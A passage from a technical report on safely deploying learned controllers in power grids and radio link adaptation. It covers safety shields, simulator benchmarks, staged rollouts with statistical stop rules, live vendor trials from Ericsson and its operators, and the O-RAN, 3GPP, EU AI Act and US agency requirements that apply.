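If the controller was trained in a simulator with the same equal split, it learned that this action was safe, and the shield will allow it too. A shield can catch a controller's bad decisions, but not an error in the model that both use. The cooling controller that Google and Trane tested live used the same model to choose its actions and to screen them, and it still broke some limits.

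A safety margin can cover a known range of error. The unequal split makes the flow on A 10% higher than predicted. If the total can also be 5% higher than forecast, the flow on A can reach 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the prediction. The shield should therefore allow a predicted flow of at most 100 / 1.155 = 86.6 MW per line.

| Rule in the shield | Highest forecast total it allows | Worst actual flow on A |
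|---|---|---|
| No margin | 200 MW | 115.5 MW |
| Margin for the unequal split | 181.8 MW | 105 MW |
| Margin for the split and the forecast | 173.2 MW | 100 MW |
| N-1 rule, with a margin for the forecast | 95.2 MW | 55 MW, or 100 MW if B fails |

The N-1 rule is much stricter. It also makes the error in the split harmless, because after one line fails, the other carries all the power, regardless of how the two shared it before.

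The operator could also have found the error before acting. At 150 MW the model predicts 75 MW on each line, but the meter on line A reads 82.5 MW. A shield should make this comparison continuously and raise an alarm when its model's predictions differ from the meter readings.

### Approving actions with a simplified grid model

Westerbeck and colleagues describe ToOp, a tool from the grid company Elia Group that searches for switching actions to relieve overloads. It uses a genetic algorithm rather than RL, randomly changing and recombining candidates and keeping the best. To test thousands of candidates a second, it calculates flows with the DC approximation, a linear model that ignores voltage limits. A slower calculation with the full AC model then checks the most promising candidates and can reject actions that the simpler model approved.

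On one of the two test grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the AC check. About a quarter failed because the overload did not shrink or more lines exceeded their limits, although the DC model had predicted an improvement in every case. A shield that relied on the DC model would have allowed all of these actions.

Many other candidates failed because the AC calculation found no solution. Westerbeck and colleagues suspect that voltage collapse explains much of this, but a poor starting guess or faulty data can also prevent the calculation from finding one, so some of the rejected actions may have been safe. The 16.9% also comes from a single moment on one historical day. The search favours candidates with good DC scores, so it tends to pick those whose scores are too optimistic, and training a controller in a simulator has the same bias.

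Even the AC check does not cover short-circuit currents or whether the grid remains stable in the moments after a switch opens, so operators have to study these separately.

### What Grid2Op includes and leaves out

Most research on RL for grid switching uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. It advances in five-minute steps and calculates power flows with the AC model. It includes thermal limits, planned maintenance, random line failures, limits on how fast generators can change their output, and waiting times before a line can be switched again. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes how these disconnections can leave some demand unmet, which counts as a blackout and ends the run.

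Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, list several simplifications:

- The demand and generation data are synthetic.
- The largest grid in their benchmark has 118 substations, while real grids can have thousands of connection points.
- Lines fail at random, whereas operators check every possible single failure.
- The simulator lets overloaded lines disconnect, whereas real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs.
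- Any element can connect to either busbar, which is not true of real substations.

The five-minute steps also leave out the seconds after a switch opens.

### RL2Grid and the operators' rules

RL2Grid is a benchmark of 39 tasks in Grid2Op. In 32 of them the controller switches lines and splits substations, and in seven it adjusts generators and batteries. The goal is to keep the grid running for a month, or about 8,000 steps. The team included staff from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, and the operators helped to define the safety constraints and two simple rules based on their own practice:

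- *Idle:* do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit.
- *Recovery:* while every line is below 95%, return the substations to their original layout, one per step.

Above 95%, the RL controller chooses the action. The table gives the share of the month that the grid survived when PPO, a standard RL algorithm, chose from 50 switching actions.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
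|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules helped in almost every case, but even with them the larger grids lasted little more than a week at best. Without the rules, two other algorithms, DQN and SAC, scored 0.07 and 0.17 on the smallest grid. That may be no better than doing nothing. In tests by Fabrizio and colleagues on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, a controller that never acts survived for 8% of the period in one set of ten episodes and 12% in another. On the tasks that adjust generators, no algorithm scored above 0.25 on any of the four grids.

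Marchesini and colleagues did not test the operators' rules without RL, so we cannot tell from the scores whether RL does better than the rules alone. The researchers also stopped training after 48 hours, and longer training might have improved the results.

They also tried to build safety into training by adding penalties for overloads and blackouts to PPO. This version controlled the smallest grid poorly and broke its overload limits more severely than ordinary PPO did. They suspect that the penalties made the task too hard to learn. Penalties in training therefore cannot replace a check while the controller runs.

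The recovery rule is also an example of returning to a known state, which can be slow on a grid. A controller that has changed three substations needs at least 15 minutes to undo the changes, and the layouts in between may be worse than the ones at either end. In one of Westerbeck and colleagues' cases, a pair of substation splits cut the overload from 1,269 MW to 163 MW, but the tool rejected every candidate with only one split. An operator who undid the pair one split at a time would pass through a layout with only one split.

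### A shielding study in simulation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield in Grid2Op. At each step, a trained network proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. Malik calls the combination hierarchical because the network sets the strategy and the shield handles safety.

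Malik trained the controllers on a 14-substation grid, then tested them on that grid, with and without a forced line failure, and on a larger grid with no further training. Malik describes the larger grid as having 118 connection points, but the 59 lines and 37 loads listed in the paper match the 36-substation grid in RL2Grid. In the table, a peak loading of 1 means the busiest line reached its limit.

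| Test | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Ordinary RL | 164 | 0.92 | none |
| Small grid, normal | Ordinary RL with shield | 188 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Small grid, normal | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Small grid, line failure | Ordinary RL | 50 | 1.21 | none |
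| Small grid, line failure | Ordinary RL with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line failure | Hierarchical RL with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Ordinary RL | 200 | 0.88 | none |
| Larger grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical RL without shield | 200 | 0.98 | none |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical RL with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

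After a line failure, the shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14% over the limit. Part of the reason may be that the shield can only replace the controller's action with doing nothing, which doesn't relieve a line that the failure has already overloaded.

The hierarchical controller survived all 200 steps in that test, but its shield blocked only one action in every four episodes. The network must therefore account for most of the difference. Malik does not report how that network performs without the shield after a line failure, so the test does not separate the network's effect from the shield's.

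On the larger grid, every controller survived, including the one with no protection, so the test cannot show that the shield prevented blackouts. The test was also short. It lasted 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, while RL2Grid runs for a month.

The biggest limitation is that the shield makes its predictions with Grid2Op, the same simulator it is tested in. Its 2% margin looks sufficient because its model has almost no error. In the example of the two parallel lines, a 98% threshold would have allowed the harmful action. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast, reliable model or conservative approximations, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later. Malik's study and RL2Grid both tested controllers only in simulation.

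### What grid operators use

The learned or automated switching tools closest to daily use advise human operators. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has deployed one called GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes its first version, which covers nine substations in part of the 110 kV grid. The tool uses the DC model, without RL, to search for good switching plans for the next day. It then checks a small selection with the AC software that TenneT already uses in operations, and a human operator makes the final choice.

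In the first deployment, TenneT gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which it can update about once a month, and tests that list against each day's forecast. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening. The shortlist also limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, because staff have already reviewed every plan on it.

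Viebahn and colleagues calculated from forecasts that simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They left a comparison with real-time data to future work, so the figures do not show how much the plans reduced actual loads. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster's (2025) master's thesis carried out at TenneT, confirms that the tool is in the control room and that advice passes only from the tool to the operator.

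Planners at two European grid operators were evaluating ToOp in May 2026. In one historical case for each grid, it cut the total overload under the N-1 rule, from 1,269 to 160 MW in the first and from 2,637 to 905 MW in the second. The whole process takes less than 15 minutes, which leaves operators time to review the proposals. In the second case, operators would probably prefer a plan that left 918 MW of overload but split no substations, because the 13 MW difference is barely larger than a typical forecast error.

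Both comparisons use a grid with no corrective switching as the baseline, although human operators already switch. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found that planned switching in that grid already achieves about 70% of the theoretical benefit. An automated tool can therefore add much less than a comparison against no switching suggests.

Other projects have used real data without giving software control of the grid. The German research project *InnOpTEM* developed four methods, one of them based on RL, and describes them mainly as decision support. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) applies the project's mathematical optimizer to real cases from the four German grid operators. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission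 Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT data to calculate the best switching plans for a whole day under the DC model. These plans give future learned controllers an exact benchmark.

Chinese researchers have also applied RL to voltage control (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) and to line flow control, using planning cases from Zhejiang province (*Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021). *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China grid. Three of its controllers fixed every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 16 to 86 of 20,000 cases.

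None of these studies reports an RL controller acting on a live transmission grid. Such trials may exist elsewhere, but the published evidence for RL on grids is much weaker than for cooling plants or particle accelerators, where controllers have run real equipment for months.

### LOLLA and the limits of a learned correction

LOLLA applies residual control to link adaptation. It keeps the standard table that turns SINR into an MCS, but a neural network replaces OLLA's step-by-step correction:

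MCS = table(measured SINR + learned offset)

The network uses 13 inputs to set a new offset for every transmission, including the SINR, four statistics of the radio channel, the last three MCS choices and their results, and the BLER over the last 100 slots. An offset of zero leaves the table's choice unchanged.

The offset can range from −31 to +31 dB, while the whole table spans only 30.6 dB. The network can therefore pick almost any MCS in almost any conditions, so this bound offers little protection. Wang and colleagues chose this wide range so that the network could reproduce anything OLLA does, which supports their mathematical argument that the best possible network is at least as good as OLLA. As a rule of thumb, 4 dB corresponds to three MCS levels, so a bound of ±3 dB would keep the choice within about two levels of the table's, but it would also limit the possible gain.

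The second protection is a limit on the error rate. During training, a success earns a reward proportional to the throughput, and a failure costs a penalty λ. After each batch of training data, the program updates the penalty:

new λ = old λ + 0.05 × (measured BLER − target BLER)

During training, the penalty λ grows when the network's block error rate (BLER) is above the target and shrinks when it is below. With a target of 1%, the trained network reached a BLER of 1.3%, compared with 2.6% for OLLA with step sizes set for the same target. But λ is not used after training, so nothing enforces the limit in service.

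The main results come from simulations of 3GPP's TDL-A channel, with a BLER target of 9.1%:

| Maximum Doppler shift | Throughput gain over OLLA |
|---|---|
| 10 Hz | within 3% |
| 50 Hz | 15% |
| 100 Hz | 46% |
| 200 Hz | 92% |
| 400 Hz | 75% |

In these tests, the signal-to-noise ratio jumped to a new random value between −5 and 25 dB in 30% of slots. Real shadowing changes far more slowly. In another test at a Doppler shift of 100 Hz, with a target of 5% and a constant signal-to-noise ratio, LOLLA and OLLA had comparable throughput, so much of the 46% gain at that Doppler shift may depend on the artificial jumps.

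The network trained on TDL-A, a channel with a blocked path, kept its BLER near the target on two other blocked-path channels it had not trained on. On TDL-D, which has a clear path, its BLER rose to 27%, while OLLA's stayed at 9.7%. LOLLA still delivered 15% more data than OLLA, which would be fine for a download but not for a link with a strict reliability target. A comparison network that chose the MCS directly, without the table, failed 52.7% of the time and delivered 23% less data than OLLA. Keeping the table therefore reduced the damage but did not keep the error rate within its limit.

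Wang and colleagues argue that their design provides "simulation-to-deployment parity". LOLLA controls the uplink, from phone to base station, so the base station chooses the MCS and detects directly whether each block decoded, without relying on late or rounded reports from the phone. The simulator also runs the same signal-processing code as a production base station built on Nvidia's platform. These features remove several possible observation gaps. With one user, the control loop took a median of 355 microseconds, within the 500-microsecond slot, but a median does not show how often decisions arrive late.

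The parity applies to the software and its interfaces. The radio channel is still a 3GPP model, and the simulated signal contains noise but no interference from other cells. This matters because the error rate tripled under TDL-D even though the code and interfaces were identical. The study lists over-the-air testing as future work.

An operator could add the missing run-time protection fairly easily. Over 1,000 slots, or half a second if every slot carries data, about 91 transmissions should fail under LOLLA in familiar conditions, but about 270 on a channel like TDL-D. A rule that returns control to OLLA after 180 failures within 1,000 slots would distinguish the two cases with few false alarms. A detector that monitors the channel statistics might react sooner. When Wang and colleagues trained on both TDL-A and TDL-D, the network used those statistics to tell the channels apart, and its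 BLER stayed near the target on both.

While LOLLA is in control, the base station bypasses OLLA, so OLLA's own offset may be badly out of date when it takes over. An offset that starts too high would cause more failures just after the alarm, and one that starts too low would reduce throughput somewhat until OLLA slowly raised it.

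## Releasing the controller in stages and meeting standards and law

A staged release limits how many people a faulty controller can affect while engineers look for the fault. It adds to run-time protections, which limit what the controller can do at any moment.

| Stage | Question | Enter when | Stop when | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Does the controller make sensible choices on real inputs? | Engineers have frozen the version and tested it in simulation | It produces impossible outputs, or many inputs lie outside its training range | Results of choices that differ from the recorded ones |
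| Hardware in the loop | Does it run on the real equipment in time? | Replay raised no unexplained faults | A decision arrives late and no safe default takes its place | Errors in the emulated channel and traffic |
| Shadow mode | Do live inputs resemble the training inputs? | Timing holds under full load | Inputs go missing, or engineers cannot explain its disagreements with the old controller | How the system would respond to its actions |
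| One site | Does it work when it acts, and can staff switch it off? | Staff have rehearsed the return to the old controller | A stop rule triggers | Small gains, rare failures and behaviour at other kinds of site |
| Randomized group of sites | How much of the change comes from the controller? | The site stayed within its limits, and the operator has fixed the measures in advance | A stop rule triggers at any site, or dropped calls rise across the group | Very rare failures, and seasons or events outside the trial |
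| Wider release | Does the performance last? | The group trial showed a gain without unacceptable harm | A drift alarm or stop rule triggers | The continuing benefit, unless some sites keep the old controller |

A new version of the controller has to start again from replay, because the existing evidence is about the old version. It may pass through the early stages quickly.

### Tests before the controller acts

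Besides confirming that the software runs, replay can test how the controller responds to changed inputs. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) recommends two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In link adaptation, for example, swapping the identity numbers of two phones should leave their MCS choices unchanged. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect engineers can predict, such as raising the SINR by 3 dB with everything else equal, which should not lead to a sparser scheme. The team that built the Google and Trane cooling controller used a directional expectation test to find that its model ignored the settings.

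Ericsson also describes a controller that saves energy by switching antennas on and off. Before moving it from the simulator to a customer's network, engineers calculated how much each input contributed to its decisions. After the move, they used a second method to summarize its behaviour as readable rules and checked those against what they expected. Engineers can use such explanations to find a controller that relies on the wrong input, but not to confirm that an action will have the expected effect, because the controller may have learned the wrong response to the right input from its simulator.

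On hardware, engineers should record the longest delay as well as the average, because the time budgets Soldati and colleagues give apply to the worst case. They should also deliberately cut off the controller's output to check that the default takes over.

### Why shadow mode cannot show the response

In shadow mode, the new controller logs its choices without acting on them, so the log contains only the results of the old controller's choices.

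Suppose OLLA sends 1,000 blocks and 9% fail, with the failures spread evenly over the cases below. A channel that can carry a dense scheme can normally carry a sparser one too, so we can infer how some of the new controller's choices would have turned out.

| New controller's choice | Blocks | Failures under OLLA | Result of the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scheme | 500 | 45 | 45 failures, 455 successes |
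| Sparser scheme | 200 | 18 | 182 successes, 18 unknown |
| Denser scheme | 300 | 27 | 27 failures, 273 unknown |

The new controller's BLER could be anywhere from 7.2% (72 failures) to 36.3% (363 failures). Most of the unknown results are for denser schemes, which would have to provide much of any gain. A longer run in shadow mode would not narrow this range.

The controller's inputs would change too. In shadow mode, the recent ACKs, NACKs and MCS choices all result from OLLA's decisions. Once the new controller takes over, they result from its own decisions, and a small error in one can feed back into the next.

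Other cells may also react. Suppose a controller raises a cell's transmit power by 1 dB whenever its SINR is below a target. If two neighbouring cells run the controller live, each increase lowers the other cell's SINR and prompts another increase, until both reach full power. Neither cell's shadow-mode log would record this, because the neighbouring cell's power does not respond in shadow mode.

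Shadow mode is still worth running for at least a week, so that it covers weekday rush hours and a weekend. It can reveal missing inputs, unfamiliar phones and decisions that come too late when a base station is busy, without affecting users.

### From one site to a randomized group

The first live site should be one where a failure would do little harm and staff can respond quickly. An operator can alternate the old and new controllers there, as in the Google and Trane cooling trials. One site can't represent the rest of the network, especially if the operator chose it because it was performing poorly.

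The next stage assigns clusters of cells at random to the old or new controller. Suppose a cluster's throughput changes from one month to the next with a standard deviation of 8%, even with no change of controller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 / 5)² = 40 clusters

or 80 in total. A gain of 10% would need only about 10 clusters per group. Cells on the border between two clusters receive interference from both controllers, so it is best to leave them out of the comparison.

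Comparing dropped-call rates also takes a large group, in this case because drops are rare. If 0.2% of calls normally drop, detecting a rise to 0.25% with the same certainty takes about 141,000 calls per group, and more if dropped calls cluster in time or place. A site with 5,000 calls a day would need four weeks under each controller. Links with much stricter reliability targets are subject to the limits on testing for rare failures, so they need a back-up whatever the trial finds.

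### A stop rule with numbers

Suppose the BLER at the first site averages 10% under OLLA, and the operator will tolerate a rise of less than 2 percentage points. If blocks failed independently, about 5,300 would be enough to tell 10% from 12% with a 1% risk of error in either direction. A cell that sends 1,000 blocks a second would send that many in about five seconds.

Five seconds is too short, because the BLER also varies with the users' positions and the traffic. Suppose that in the operator's records, the hourly average BLER under OLLA has a standard deviation of 0.8 points around the normal value for that hour. If the hours vary independently, a four-hour average has a standard deviation of 0.8 / √4 = 0.4 points.

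A rollback threshold of 11% is then 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, and a harmless controller would exceed it in only 0.6% of four-hour windows. But a two-week trial contains 84 windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. Raising the threshold to 11.5% solves this.

| Part of the rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline BLER | 10% |
| Tolerated increase | less than 2 percentage points |
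| Sample | every four-hour window |
| Rollback threshold | window average above 11.5% |
| Chance of a false alarm in two weeks | 0.7% |
| Chance of catching a true BLER of 12% | 89% in one window, 99% within two |

This rule detects a modest, lasting rise. Sudden failures need a faster rule as well, such as the one suggested above for LOLLA, which switches back to OLLA after 180 failures in 1,000 slots.

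The baseline has to come from the site itself, because not every cell will aim for a 10% BLER. Ericsson already uses AI to tune the BLER target in its 4G systems, according to its paper *Approaching AI-native RANs through generalization and scalability of learning*.

The tolerated increase is harder to choose. In You and colleagues' walking test, 14% of transmissions failed under the neural controller and 10% under OLLA. The rule above would have rolled back the neural controller, even though it delivered 70% more data. For ordinary broadband, an operator could allow a higher BLER as long as throughput, delay and packets lost after all retransmissions stay within limits. Those losses can grow faster than the BLER. If each of four attempts failed independently at the same rate, raising that rate from 10% to 12% would increase packet loss from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. A safety service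 should therefore have its own stop rule, based on packets that miss their deadline.

### Ericsson's live trials

Ericsson's learned link adaptation is the closest real system to the running case, and several operators have tested it on live networks. The gains below are the companies' own figures.

| | Bell Canada | Optus, Australia | T-Mobile US | Orange Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | Announced March 2026 | From spring 2025, results in May 2026 | July 2026 |
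| Scale | Not stated | One site | Several markets, number of sites not stated | Madrid |
| Baseline | Not stated | "Static rules" | "Legacy rule-based methods" | Not in the published summary |
| Throughput gain | Up to 20% | More than 20% per cell in medium to poor radio conditions | Up to 15% | Not in the published summary |
| Gain in spectral efficiency | Up to 10% | Not stated | Close to 10% | Not in the published summary |
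| How the controller was trained | Not disclosed | By reinforcement learning; whether in a simulator or on live data is not stated | Not disclosed | Not in the published summary |
| Dropped calls | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not in the published summary |
| Worst-served users | Not reported | No separate figure | Not reported | Not in the published summary |

The Bell Canada announcement, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Ericsson and Bell Canada successfully test AI-native link adaptation*, gives so little detail about the test that the trade press disagreed on where it took place. Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech* says it ran on Bell's live network, while RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson, Bell Canada boost performance with AI-native link adaptation* says it ran at Ericsson's research site in Ottawa. The live network is more likely, because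 the announcement mentions Ottawa only as the place where Ericsson developed the software.

Ericsson (2026) reports the Optus gain only for medium to poor radio conditions, where there is more room for improvement. If users in those conditions received 30% of the site's data and nobody else gained anything, a 20% improvement for them would raise the site's total by 6%. Optus planned to extend the software to more sites in the second half of 2026. By September, Optus was reporting gains on its live network from link adaptation and two other AI features (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*).

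T-Mobile's trial is the strongest of the four. It began early in the second quarter of 2025 and spread to Los Angeles, New York, New Jersey and Salt Lake City, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*. Ericsson (2026) says the results at scale matched earlier tests in smaller areas. This is evidence that the gain does not depend on one favourable site, but it would be more convincing with figures for each market and a description of how the companies chose the comparison cells.

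The Orange trial ran on a live standalone 5G network, which does not rely on 4G equipment. The summary of Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports an improvement on installed equipment but does not give its size.

The throughput figures are hard to compare because they depend on how busy the cells were. In a simple model where downloads arrive at random and share a cell equally,

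average download speed ≈ capacity − traffic carried

Suppose a cell has a capacity of 100 Mb/s and better link adaptation raises it to 110 Mb/s.

| Traffic carried | Speed before | Speed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 90 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 11% |
| 33 Mb/s | 67 Mb/s | 77 Mb/s | 15% |
| 50 Mb/s | 50 Mb/s | 60 Mb/s | 20% |

The Bell and T-Mobile results could therefore reflect the same 10% gain in capacity at different loads. They may also have other causes, since the "up to" figures for throughput and spectral efficiency may come from different cells. Spectral efficiency is better for comparing trials, though it also varies with the mix of users.

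Part of the gain could also come from replacing a poorly tuned OLLA baseline. OLLA is itself adaptive, and none of the announcements gives its step sizes or error target.

The trials do not measure a sim-to-real gap either, because the published figures include no simulated score for the same controller. It is unclear how much of the controller's training took place in a simulator. Ericsson's *How to deploy AI in mobile networks* says in general terms that digital twins help to train its models and introduce new functions, but de Looper's *Ericsson AI in RAN* reports that the company also retrains or fine-tunes models on data from the network. Ericsson's published simulation study of link adaptation found gains of similar size, which is encouraging, but the product may not use the same controller.

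Ericsson has disclosed more about another feature it tested with Optus, a model that predicts whether a phone is within range of another frequency. TelecomDrive (2026) reports that Ericsson developed the model from months of live data and that it can be retrained for each cell. Operators would understand much better what the trials show if Ericsson disclosed the same details about link adaptation.

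### Wider use and independent evidence

The software has since moved well beyond trials. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports that in November 2026 Ericsson's technology chief estimated that about 60,000 network nodes run the company's AI radio software, with gains of 20–25% from the first models. The post also cites a Light Reading report of a gain of around 10% from AI link adaptation at 60,000 base stations. IEEE Techblog found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two figures, though the higher one may include other features. With that many nodes, operators would probably notice frequent, severe failures, but the number of nodes doesn't show how often a few users lose service.

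More operators are trialling AI radio features or running them live. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, counts around 15 such Ericsson customers, and Tanner, in *Vodafone Egypt trials Ericsson’s AI-native RAN link solution*, reports another link-adaptation trial in November. These are also company announcements, not independent measurements. De Looper calls the T-Mobile results "vendor figures from a friendly trial" and advises caution about the upper end of the range. Samsung's field trial, described earlier, has the same weakness.

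Some operators want better evidence before they commit. IEEE Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check* reports that Orange's Bruno Zerbib wants field data on efficiency and total cost before adopting the graphics-processor design that Nokia and Nvidia promote. Vodafone opened a test centre in Málaga in November 2026 to compare processors for AI radio software under common benchmarks. The centre could provide figures that do not come from the manufacturers, but a processor benchmark does not replace a randomized trial with live users.

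Such a trial should also report results for the users with the worst service. Ericsson's *AI journey in RAN report* shows that this is possible, since it gives separate field gains in throughput of 11.6% for heavy users and 50% at the cell edge. Both figures measure speed, but the operator of a vehicle service also needs to know how often the connection fails.

### What the standards ask

The O-RAN Alliance writes specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from different makers. In the 2021 edition of its technical report on the AI workflow, the Alliance states that some offline learning should always come first, even for RL, and that engineers must train and test a model before deploying it. These principles rule out starting RL from scratch on a live network, but they don't specify how well a model must perform in testing.

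O-RAN's two platforms for control software handle decisions that take at least 10 milliseconds, such as adjusting antenna tilt or moving users between cells. Link adaptation is faster and runs inside the base station, so the principles are more a guide to good practice there than a direct requirement.

3GPP's specification TS 28.105 covers the management of learned functions. It separates four stages: training and testing, emulation, deployment, and live use. In emulation, which the specification treats as optional, the model is run in a test environment to evaluate it before it reaches the target network. The specification also provides ways to monitor a model's performance in service and to describe the conditions in which it was trained and those in which it is expected to run. An operator can compare the two descriptions before activating the model, but how informative a match is depends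 on which conditions the manufacturer lists.

A related problem arises when the model runs in the phone but depends on the network's settings. For beam prediction, 3GPP's Release 19 lets the network send an identifier that the phone can use to check whether those settings are consistent with those used in training.

The standards leave the choice of MCS to the base station's manufacturer, so current deployments use proprietary models, as Converge Digest's *T-Mobile and Ericsson trial AI-native RAN scheduler on live 5G Advanced network* notes. Equipment must still pass 3GPP's conformance tests, but many of these use simplified versions of the standard TDL channels. A model trained on the same family of channels could pass the tests and still perform badly on a real street.

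Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* calls for a repeated cycle of testing, monitoring and updating, which conventional radio features hardly need. Nokia Bell Labs' *Scaling up AI/ML for cellular radio access* suggests a fallback with a guaranteed minimum performance, and says a function without such a fallback would have to meet the strictest requirements itself. This favours designs that keep OLLA ready to take over.

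### What the law asks

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe safety components as those, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the system does not need to function.

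By that description, a controller that only raises download speeds is probably not a safety component. A shield that prevents power lines from overloading is much more likely to be one. Link adaptation for vehicle messages falls in between, because the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. The manufacturer and operator should agree on the classification before the first live site, because it determines how they may run the trial.

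Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. Companies should confirm the date in the consolidated Act before relying on the delay.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, keep technical records and test against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and mentions back-up and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in service, its design must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. The link-adaptation controller that stops trying dense schemes and then retrains on its own data is an example of this feedback loop.

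Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions before a high-risk system goes on the market. The national authority must approve the provider's test plan, and a test may last up to six months, extendable once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Both conditions are difficult to apply to infrastructure. Thousands of phones may pass through a trial cell in a day, and it is unclear whether their owners count as participants. Although an operator can quickly switch back to OLLA, the effects of a decision that causes a blackout cannot be reversed.

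In the United States and allied countries, the main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published with partners in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The nonbinding document advises owners of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

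People cannot approve each MCS choice when a controller makes a thousand a second. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI* paper raises the same problem for software agents that act faster than people can react, and recommends using conventional algorithms to check and constrain the agents' actions. For link adaptation, human oversight would then mean that staff set the stop rules, watch the results and can switch the controller off.

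The requirements differ in how far simulated evidence can satisfy them:

| Requirement | Role of simulated evidence |
|---|---|
| O-RAN: train and test before deployment | Can count towards both, since the principle does not demand live data |
| 3GPP: emulation | Is the purpose of the step, which remains optional |
| 3GPP: match training and operating conditions | Must come with a description of the simulated conditions |
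| 3GPP: monitor performance in service | Cannot replace live measurements |
| AI Act: representative training and test data | Has to reflect the place and setting where the system will run |
| AI Act: accuracy and robustness | Can support the case, but the duty continues after release |
| AI Act: testing in real-world conditions | Does not count, because the Act defines these tests as taking place outside simulated environments |
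| AI Act: report serious incidents | Has no role, because the duty concerns events in service |
| US and allied guidance: testing, oversight and fail-safes | Can help to test the controller and rehearse failures, but cannot replace oversight in service |

None of these texts sets a maximum sim-to-real gap or a minimum number of live trials, so the operator has to choose those limits and be able to defend them.
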